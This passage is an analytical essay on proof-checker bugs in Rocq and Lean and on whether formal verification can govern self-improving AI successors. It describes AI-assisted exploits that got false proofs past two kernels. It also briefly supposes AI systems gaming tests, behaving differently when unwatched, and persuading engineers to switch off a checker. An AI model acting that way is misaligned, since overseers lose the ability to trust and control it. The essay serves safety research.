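Most of the fixed bugs were programming mistakes, not errors in Rocq's type theory. The largest group, 19 of the 49, affected the code that computes expressions when the kernel tests whether two of them are equal. Rocq has three programs for this. One is fairly simple, and the other two gain speed by compiling expressions to bytecode or to native machine code. The two fast ones caused most of the trouble:

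- The bytecode program could confuse constructors of a type that had more than 256 of them.
- The native-code program gave the names `α` and `__U03b1_` the same translation, which was enough to make True and False equal.
- On 32-bit computers, three releases multiplied large numbers incorrectly.

Other entries describe miscounted variables or lost constraints between universes.

Rocq also comes with coqchk, a separate checker that rereads compiled files. It has no bytecode or native-code program, so it was not affected by most of the bugs in that group. Enrico Tassi found a universe bug by running coqchk on a large mathematical library that the main system had accepted. But a flaw in template polymorphism lasted from 2006 to 2019, and both versions of coqchk that the developers tested accepted the exploit.

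MetaRocq's proof would not have exposed that flaw, because its verified checker leaves out template polymorphism and the module system. At least eight of the fixed bugs were in those two features.

A more recent flaw was in the guard check, which MetaRocq treats as an oracle. According to an August 2026 entry in Red Hat's bug tracker (2026), the check mishandled groups of functions that call one another inside a larger recursive function. When it looked for parameters that stay the same throughout the recursion, it examined only the calls that each function makes to itself. A parameter could therefore grow when one function called another, and Rocq would still treat it as getting smaller. This allowed a definition that never terminates, and with it a number equal to its own successor, which makes False provable. Red Hat also recorded a flaw, fixed in Rocq 9.2.0, that allowed a type equal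 to its own negation.

Users can ask Rocq which axioms a theorem depends on, but this audit can fail too. Red Hat describes a bug that left universe checking switched off after a module closed, while Rocq reported that it was on. A user could then prove False, and the audit would list no axioms. No fix was available at the time of the report. VulnCheck describes another gap in the audit, involving definitions that Rocq copies from one module into another. The developers list it as unfixed, but coqchk rejects the resulting file.

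The list rates many bugs as unlikely to come up by chance. That is reassuring if users are honest, but much less so if a person or an AI system is looking for a way to get a false proof accepted.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar, who had helped write the reflection tool for HOL, published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It had no unproved gaps, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it as issue #14576. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

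De Moura traces the bug to nested inductive types, which the kernel handles by replacing the inner type with an auxiliary type and checking the result. Suppose each node of a tree holds a `Box e Tree`. `Box` takes two parameters, a label and a type, and its constructor stores a member of the type but does not use the label. The kernel builds the auxiliary type by copying this constructor and filling in the parameters. The label `e` does not appear in the copy, so the kernel never checked it. An attacker could use an ill-typed expression as the label and exploit it to prove False.

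Lean's elaborator does check the label, so ordinary source code could not trigger the bug. An exploit needed a metaprogram, a program that runs while Lean processes a file, to send the declaration directly to the kernel. De Moura rejected suggestions to restrict metaprograms because the kernel is supposed to be safe whatever the elaborator does, and an attacker could also bypass the elaborator by writing a compiled file directly. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026), the sandboxed procedure that Lean's guide recommends for suspicious proofs did not stop the exploit either. The procedure keeps hostile programs away from the kernel, but it still relied on the kernel to check the exported proof.

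The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, because of an unrelated bug. nanoda did check the label, but when an expression extracted a field from a structure, it failed to verify the name of the structure's type. The disproof put an expression that exploited this second bug in the place that the official kernel never inspected. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and a fix had appeared a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that the bugs surfaced together because AI models had become strong enough to find them.

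A second checker gives less protection against an attacker than against accidents. If two independent checkers each accepted one bad proof in a thousand at random, both would accept only one in a million. But an attacker can find a bug in each checker and combine them, which may only double the work. The second checker still helps, because a single proof has to exploit both bugs before either is fixed.

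Lean4Lean gave no extra protection in this case. Its handling of inductive types is ported from the official kernel, so it had the same bug, and Carneiro had not yet verified that part. De Moura expects that finishing the verification would have exposed the bug. The previous month, slides from Lean (2026) had listed Lean4Lean among the alternative kernels and said that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs. But comparing a port with its original can reveal only mistakes made in the copying, not those the port inherited.

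### The search for more bugs

AI models contributed to several other discoveries that summer. Patrick Hulin found a kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.32.1 announced its fix six days before the fix for #14576. Hulin's bug was less serious because it required a hostile metaprogram to run in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The sandboxed procedure was safe from this bug because it checks the exported proof in a separate process.

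After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The search found more programming mistakes, and de Moura's postmortem of August 1 lists six patches for them. Exploiting these bugs required metaprograms, and nanoda caught every one. Nanoda's separately written code was useful here because nobody had tailored the exploits to nanoda's flaws.

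De Moura published a second postmortem, on the bug hunt, on August 24. By October, he was describing AI agents as "very effective at finding vulnerabilities" in Lean, including its kernel. Lean's developers distributed con-leche and made nanoda a default part of their public checking service. They also added a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, instead of possibly returning a wrong answer.

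AI has also produced proofs too long for people to inspect. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labor and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem reached 13 million lines in 11 days. People can fairly easily find an exploit in a short file by reading it, but in a proof that long they depend on the checkers and other software.

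### A fault below the kernel

The kernel is a program that depends on a compiler and a runtime, which supplies basic operations while the program runs. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a fault in the Lean runtime function that extracts part of a string. The security firm Trail of Bits found the fault while using GPT-5.6 for code review. If a program requested one byte at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gave the empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole string.

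This was enough for a false proof:

1. Lean's ordinary evaluator follows the logical definition and proves that the extracted part is empty.
2. The tactic `native_decide`, which accepts the result of compiled code, proves that the same part contains the full text.
3. The empty string therefore equals a nonempty string. This is a contradiction, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from it, as does any other statement.

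`native_decide` adds an axiom that the compiled result is right, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean's command for listing axioms showed this axiom beside the three standard ones, so anyone who ran it could see that the proof depended on compiled code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and repaired the remaining mismatch within five days. The fault had affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

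The axiom list would not help if a similar fault led a checker to accept a bad proof, the risk con-ron was built to reduce.

Rocq has had worse faults at this level. In version 8.13.0, floating-point operations in the bytecode program could overwrite memory and allow arbitrary code to run. In the Rocq forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, one participant explains that buggy tactics are harmless as long as they do not corrupt memory. But a user can corrupt Rocq's memory, and the participant did not know how to prevent this. Checking the finished proof in a fresh process, as coqchk does, at least keeps the corrupted memory out of the final check.

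### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect checker can confirm only the formal statement it receives. The first of Xena's four tests for AI-generated proofs is therefore whether that statement matches the intended theorem. The post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, ℕ includes 0, so this statement is false when a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3. Someone would probably notice this mistake, because a sound checker would reject every attempt to prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone had required a, b and c to be positive but replaced n with 4, Lean would accept a correct proof of that case, which Fermat proved, but the general theorem would remain unproved.

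In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 results with code, and in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper's main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main result. Xena suggests that OpenAI published the collection while some of the formalizations were incomplete.

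The comparison can be difficult even for an expert. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Reading the statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. According to the post, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a definition had left out a group that belongs on the list, the theorem would be false, so it should have no proof. But a definition that let in too many groups could make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof is evidence only against omitted groups.

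Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Xena's tests to the website's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. The sample is small and comes from one site, but none of the thirteen errors was of a kind that kernels check for. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) similarly separates whether the code compiles and which axioms it uses from whether the formal and informal statements agree, which it says a human has to determine by comparing them.

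A paper and its Lean code can also differ even when their main theorems match. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. A written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 relies on the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)². When the researchers asked a chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted a valid proof of the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

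They found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The proof shows that a solution can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. One lemma in the paper controls a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method.

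Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem, and they do not claim that the paper's argument is wrong. The Lean proof succeeds with the weaker estimates, so its differences from the paper give no reason to doubt the theorem, but they matter to a reader who wants to use one of the paper's lemmas or rely on its explanation of why the theorem is true.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving an ambiguity may require solving an arbitrarily hard problem. This is a worst-case result, and people can still compare a particular paper with its formal version. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that makes this easier by listing each hypothesis of a Lean theorem beside the assumption it represents in the paper. The paper's author can then confirm the match without reading the Lean proof.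 *PaperFormalizer* reports that, on one paper, the tool proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, so formalization can also uncover mistakes in the original.

### Which failures self-verification can catch

Errors in the theory are rare in this record, but a verified checker would reproduce them. Rocq's library of sets assumed that propositions that imply each other are equal. This axiom contradicted Rocq's rules for recursive definitions, so the library was inconsistent from its first appearance in version 6.1. Researchers eventually discovered the contradiction, and the developers restricted the rules in 2014.

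A specification can also be wrong even when the theory and the code are both sound. Version 8.11 of Rocq introduced an incorrect axiom about how "less than or equal" works for floating-point numbers, and users could derive False from it. An attempt to prove that the code satisfied this axiom would have exposed the mistake, unless the programmers had made the same mistake in the code.

| What failed | Example | Could self-verification catch it? |
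|---|---|---|
| Theory | Rocq's recursion rules contradicted an axiom in its library of sets | Not by proving the checker correct. A consistency proof could, but it needs an assumption from outside the theory |
| Specification | The axiom for comparing floating-point numbers | Only if the code does not contain the same mistake |
| Implementation | The unchecked label in Lean #14576 | Yes, if the proof covers that part of the code |
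| Runtime | Lean's string-extraction function | Only if the proof extends to the machine code, as it does for Milawa |
| Statement | Lean code that omits a paper's main theorem | No |

Self-verification is therefore best suited to implementation errors, which make up most of Rocq's list. But verification often does not cover the code where such errors are most likely. Lean #14576 was in the handling of inductive types, and the Rocq flaw of August 2026 was in the guard check. Lean4Lean and MetaRocq still lack full specifications for these parts because the rules are complicated, which also makes the code easy to get wrong.

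The record can't show how many bugs remain, because it contains only those that people have found and reported. Rocq's template polymorphism flaw went unrepaired for 13 years, even though the developers had fixed a narrower form of it in 2011. The burst of reports about Lean in the summer of 2026 coincided with the arrival of AI models that could find such bugs, so it does not mean that the kernel had recently become less reliable. If reports become rare again, there may be few bugs left, or the remaining ones may be too hard for current models to find.

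## Whether the method carries over to AI systems and their successors

Milawa and con-leche only check proofs, whereas an AI system that builds a successor has to judge a program that will act in the world. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that would make this judgment by proof alone.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with some ordinary method for acting in its environment, plus a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that measures success. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof of this target theorem:

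expected utility of switching now > expected utility of carrying on with the present program

When it finds such a pair, the machine switches. Carrying on with the current program would include searching for other rewrites, so the comparison covers any better program it might have found later. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal. For example, suppose the machine earns a reward whenever it presses a lever, but its initial program begins with a long calculation that earns nothing. With suitable axioms, there is a short proof that it should abandon the calculation and start pressing the lever.

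Part of the machine resembles a kernel. Search procedures can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as inserting an axiom or applying an inference rule, so they cannot add an invalid step. But the new program may overwrite these instructions and everything else except the memory reserved for the hardware.

The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. This assumption is too weak, because a consistent theory can still prove a comparison that is false. The axioms, including those about the environment, must be true.

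Schmidhuber argues that later rewrites need no separate safeguard, since a proof that switching is better already takes them into account. This is correct, but taking them into account makes the proof hard to find. One of his examples, doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, may be easy to justify, but a faster searcher reaches its next rewrite sooner, which helps only if that rewrite is good. To prove that every rewrite it might find is good, the machine would need reflection for its own theory, which the Löbian obstacle rules out. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and adds that people could not do much about those either. But people sometimes can, by moving to a stronger theory, as Davis and Myreen did when they proved Milawa sound in HOL.

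### Hardware that runs only proved code

Later proposals keep people in charge of the specification and use proofs to control what an AI system may do. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) builds on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. In this plan, AI systems discover useful algorithms, write them as ordinary programs and prove the programs correct. Special hardware then runs only programs with valid proofs. Similar devices would guard drones, laboratories and DNA synthesizers, and a further layer of rules would govern changes to the rules.

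The method is attractive mainly because the checker can be much simpler than the system it checks. A proof's validity doesn't depend on the motives of the AI that produced it, so people could use the work of a system they don't trust. Kernels already make this possible in mathematics, where con-leche can check an AI-written proof that no person has read.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a broader family of designs with three components. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The result may be an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible.

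*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) presents a small working system that applies this kind of control to self-modification. The system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and those programs can change its rules. Each change needs a proof, checked by Lean's kernel, that everything that already worked will still give the same result. One accepted change lets a number act as a function that multiplies, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. The test for accepting changes can itself change, but only if a similar test one level up approves, and Lean's kernel stays outside the system.

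### Handing over one proof at a time

These designs avoid the Löbian obstacle if somebody inspects every proof. Suppose a successor wants to take an action b and sends its parent a complete proof in T of b → G, the statement that the action leads to the goal. Once the parent has checked each line, it has its own proof of b → G and can allow the action. It doesn't have to infer that b → G is true from the fact that a proof exists, so it does not need reflection.

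The parent never learns that the successor is trustworthy in general, and it has to be present for every decision. Even a fast checker such as con-leche can take minutes to check a very large proof, which is acceptable for a theorem but too slow for a car that has to brake. For a narrow class of decisions, designers can avoid this delay with a method like `check_sound`. They prove once that any action a fast test approves is safe, and then run only the test. This requires a formal definition of "safe" for that class.

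Somebody also has to find each proof, which can take time. A kernel can reject a valid proof without causing harm, but an AI system that controls a car or a power grid may cause harm by waiting. Its designers need a fallback action that is safe whenever nobody finds a proof in time, and some situations may have no such action.

If the successor must act alone, for example on a spacecraft too far for its parent to approve each action, the checker has to travel with it. Designers who believe T is sound can approve this arrangement, but the Löbian obstacle prevents a parent that acts only on proofs in T from doing so. The checker must also stay beyond the successor's control, which is one purpose of Tegmark and Omohundro's special hardware.

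### "Safe" has no page of rules

The rules of a proof assistant's logic are short enough for experts to read. Even Rocq's core theory takes about 1,000 lines. Nobody has a comparable definition of safe behavior for a general AI system. Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection principle works for almost any formal statement used to define Safe, but it doesn't help anyone choose that statement.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that requirements such as not driving humanity extinct are hard to formalize, and suggest starting with easier ones. They consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. A proof of this would be useful, but it would still hold if an attacker tricked an employee into revealing a password and logged in with it, because the attacker would have valid credentials. Even in mathematics, where definitions are precise, people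 have published correct proofs of the wrong statement.

Side effects are even harder to specify. A program verified to be secure against attack can still damage other systems. For example, an AI system might send a series of ordinary requests to a database on the internet, and an unknown bug in the database might make that particular series erase its contents. Proving that this can't happen would require a specification that covers damage to other people's systems and a description of those systems, including their bugs.

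Supporters of formal guarantees reply that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. This reply is strongest for infrastructure. If AI can produce verified software cheaply, engineers could replace vulnerable operating systems and cryptographic code, which would make attacks by AI systems harder. But this protects particular targets and does not show that the AI itself is safe, since a harmful AI could look for unprotected targets.

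### Code, weights and the world

A checker's correctness is a theorem about a program and strings of symbols. To extend the theorem to a running machine, Davis and Myreen needed only a model of the processor. Claims about what an AI system will do in the world also need a model of the world, and that model is usually the least certain part. Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to search for design errors in the computer that helped it land. Their result covered the computer's design but not the landing, which also depended on the hardware, the atmosphere and the ground.

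*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an example of what a model can miss. An evolutionary algorithm was meant to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. It instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features its designers thought relevant would have had no radio signals, so a proof based on the same model would not have covered this solution.

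In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly anticipates this objection. The model doesn't have to be complete, and where possible it should overstate the range of what could happen. For example, a proof about a drone could allow for every wind speed up to 100 km/h, without predicting the weather. But the guarantee can't be more reliable than the model. If a proof limits the risk to one in a million, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model omits something important, the overall risk could be about 1 percent.

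For some hazards, researchers are far from having even a cautious model. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesizers to require proof that a design is safe for humans. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell was a major achievement, whereas a virus can affect a whole body for years. A model that overstated the danger enough to be reliable might reject almost every useful sequence.

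Neural networks add another difficulty because training sets their weights, the billions of numbers that determine their output, and nobody writes the rules that these numbers encode. According to the same talk, even a small language model is far too large for current verification tools, and proofs that treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact would not apply to the real system. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree that language models are too messy to verify, and they expect that the verified programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks.

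One proposal is to extract what a network has learned into a program that can be verified. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy case in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated method converted what it had learned into a Python program, and the researchers used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. Addition has a definition to check the program against, but giving good advice or managing a company does not. *Formal Verification is Overrated* predicts that explicit programs will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If that is right, developers will keep deploying networks, and the proofs will apply only to the software around them.

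### Successors whose actions nobody can foresee

Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone with an artificial general that runs a war. Engineers might verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but the general would be useful because it could invent strategies its designers had not considered. If an agent could work out every action of its successor in advance, the successor would not be smarter than the agent. They call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, and use "Vingean reflection" to mean reasoning about a smarter agent without predicting its individual actions.

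People already reason informally about systems whose actions they cannot predict. The designers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not predict its moves. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* explains that they understood how it searched through possible games and concluded from this that it would try to win. The same restriction applies in formal work on successors, so the parent may mention actions only in general statements, such as "every action the successor takes leads to G". The parent's argument for its child had this form and failed at step B.

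A proof of an abstract property can be enough when the property is simple. People who verify a compiler don't know which programs it will compile, and MetaRocq's developers don't know which proofs their checker will receive. Their proofs can still cover every case, because one specification applies to every input and the program follows a known procedure. A successor that invents new methods has neither such a specification nor a known procedure. Its parent could restrict it to methods that are easy to analyze, as engineers do with safety-critical software, but this would remove some of the reason for building it.

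Inspecting proofs one at a time is also consistent with the Vingean principle, since checking a proof is much easier than finding it. The successor can find a strategy that its parent didn't foresee and then prove that it works. The parent needs Vingean reflection when it has to decide now whether to rely on strategies that it won't be able to inspect later.

### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

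In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano argues that the method probably does not carry over. People trust their own reasoning as far as experience supports it, much as they trust a knowledgeable colleague, and change their minds when they find an error. They have no axiom that their reasoning is right. An AI that estimates quantities as well as people do could estimate the value of building a successor in the same way, without proving that everything the successor concludes is true.

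The opposing argument depends on how many changes an AI would make. If it rewrites itself a billion times and wants the total risk of a disastrous change to stay below 1 percent, the average risk per change must be about one in 100 billion. Ordinary evidence can rarely establish that, so researchers at MIRI expected that an AI would need something close to formal proof. Christiano replies that "tens" of changes is a better estimate. Ten improvements of 30 percent each multiply efficiency by more than 13, and by then the AI is so much better at design that the earlier work is obsolete. For ten changes, the same 1 percent target allows a risk of about one in 1,000 per change. Developers could combine many small changes into one update and have the previous version monitor the new one.

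This reply is convincing about the Löbian obstacle, but some of its assumptions now look weaker. Christiano wrote that there is generally no adversary in AI design, so the rare flaws that attackers exploit matter less. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which AI helped produce, passed two checkers by exploiting a different bug in each. A system that designs successors to pass a test may exploit the test's flaws in the same way, even if it is not trying to deceive anyone.

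In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of AI safety research, asked anonymous experts to review Fallenstein and Kumar's work. Several doubted its practical relevance because they expected AI systems to use heuristics instead of proving theorems about everything. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with much of this and wrote that building practical AI out of reflective theorem provers was "in no way the goal". MIRI's *New report* (2015) had already announced a paper that said real agents were unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs. Researchers used logic because it was the best available way to represent reasoning about programs.

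Soares still defended the research, arguing that a heuristic is unlikely to work if it approximates a method that fails. The procrastination paradox is some evidence for this, since it affects certain probabilistic agents too. But logical induction has a useful form of self-trust and avoids Löb's theorem, so the failure is not universal. By 2016 the two sides mainly disagreed about whether people could make very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. Experience with proof checkers does not settle that question, because designers understand a checker's reasoning completely.

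One reviewer also noted that nobody had used the reflection tool on a real self-updating program, and that the tool seemed to lack an executable checker for proofs inside HOL. Soares reported that the follow-on project was moving slowly because HOL itself needed further development.

### Approving successors by testing

Developers today approve new AI systems mainly by testing them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) presents a coding agent, inspired by Schmidhuber's design, that modifies its own code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes the system as relaxing the requirement of proof to "empirical validation". The system keeps an archive of earlier agents, selects some as parents, lets them produce modified versions and evaluates the results. An agent that isn't the best so far can still become a parent, because its descendants may be better. The procedure that maintains the archive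 and selects parents is fixed.

Other systems relax different parts of the Gödel machine's design. In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) let a language model rewrite its own logic, including the part that decides how to make improvements, and report better results than hand-designed agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search with a score for an agent's whole line of descendants. This score is closer to the Gödel machine's target theorem, which also counts the effects of later rewrites, but it is an estimate.

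| System | What a change has to show | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | A proof of higher expected utility | Only the hardware and the memory reserved for it |
| Milawa | A proof that the new checker accepts only what the first could prove | The command processor |
| Amin's interpreter | A proof that whatever worked before still works | Lean's kernel |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Results in tests | The archive and the selection of parents |

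Developers also test trained models for unwanted behavior such as deception. Nobody has a formal definition of deception that could replace these tests. The tests examine the trained model itself, which current proofs cannot do, but they cover only the situations that the testers try. A capable model may also recognize a test and behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching.

Some limits apply to every automatic test. *The Self-Improvement Problem* considers a gate, a program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed successor. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and an improvement is any program that outputs 1. A troublesome successor q can work like this:

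1. q runs the gate on itself.
2. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0, so it is not an improvement.
3. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1, so the gate has missed an improvement.

No gate can therefore accept every improvement and nothing else. This is true even of a gate that makes random choices and may be wrong up to a third of the time. A gate that requires proof can still be safe, but it will reject some good successors. Anyone who knows that the gate never accepts a bad successor can work out that it rejects q and that q is an improvement. The gate can't use this argument to accept q, much as a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency.

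The difficulty disappears if the gate is applied to a limited number of successors and each test has a limited length, since every test can then be run to the end. But the gate then selects for the test score. *The Self-Improvement Problem* constructs a series of updates in which the score rises at every step while true performance falls. For instance, if each test lasts an hour, each update could get more done in that hour than the last but cause more damage afterwards, and a gate that kept using the same test would approve the whole series.

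### An AI that replaces its proof checker

Suppose an AI system maintains a company's software and may install a change only if a checker accepts a proof that the change preserves certain files. The system wants a faster checker. This is the case that fits the experience with kernels best, because the new program's task has a complete definition:

1. People fix the statement to prove, which is that the new checker accepts only what the original theory can prove. They read this statement and its definitions themselves.
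2. The AI writes the new checker and the proof. Its motives don't matter at this stage if the current checker is sound.
3. The current checker and at least one independently written checker examine the proof.
4. The engineers build the new program with two different compilers, or verify the machine code.
5. They test that the new checker accepts old proofs at a useful speed, or ask for a proof that it accepts everything the old one did.
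6. The new checker takes over, while the old one rechecks a sample of its decisions.

As with Milawa's upgrades, the AI does not need reflection for any of this. If the theory is unsound or the definition of "preserves the files" is wrong, the new checker inherits the problem. People have to judge both, as they did before the replacement.

### An AI that replaces its goals or weights

Now suppose the same AI wants to replace its neural network with a newly trained one. The procedure stops at step 1, because it is unclear what the proof should establish. The candidates are either too narrow or too hard to state:

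| Statement to prove | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The new network gives the same output for every input | It rules out any improvement except speed |
| It gives the same output wherever the old output was good | Somebody has to define which outputs were good |
| It scores higher on a fixed set of tests | A computer can confirm this, but it covers only those tests |
| It pursues the same goal | Nobody has a formal definition of the goal that a network's weights encode |
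| Everything it does will be safe | This needs a definition of safety, a model of the world and trust in reasoning that the parent can't foresee |

The second statement resembles the standard that Amin's interpreter applies. That standard works there because the old interpreter either gives a result or fails, and its results are correct by definition. But a network always gives some output, and developers train a new one partly because some of the old outputs were wrong.

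A Gödel machine may replace its goal, since its utility function is an explicit formula. Schmidhuber allows this only if the new formula is provably better according to the old one. For example, the machine might switch to a simpler formula that takes less time to compute, if that would earn more of the original reward. This rule keeps the goal from drifting, but it also makes mistakes in the original formula hard to correct. If the designers left out something important, the machine would make the correction only if it happened to serve the faulty goal.

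An AI built from a neural network can copy its own weights perfectly, but that gives it little insight into what a different set of weights would do. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* distinguishes a complete *structural* description, which is enough for a machine to reproduce itself, from the complete *functional* description that self-improvement requires. The AI is then in much the same position as its developers. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) argues that such a system would have reason to fear a more capable successor, just as people do, and would probably avoid creating one. It allows exceptions, such as a system that has solved the alignment problem or one not capable enough to recognize the danger.

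Developers could still let the weights change while keeping the checker fixed. Each new network would have to prove that its software changes preserve the files. A network with bad intentions could not get around a sound checker by arguing well, but it could do anything the checker does not control, such as persuading an engineer to turn the checker off.
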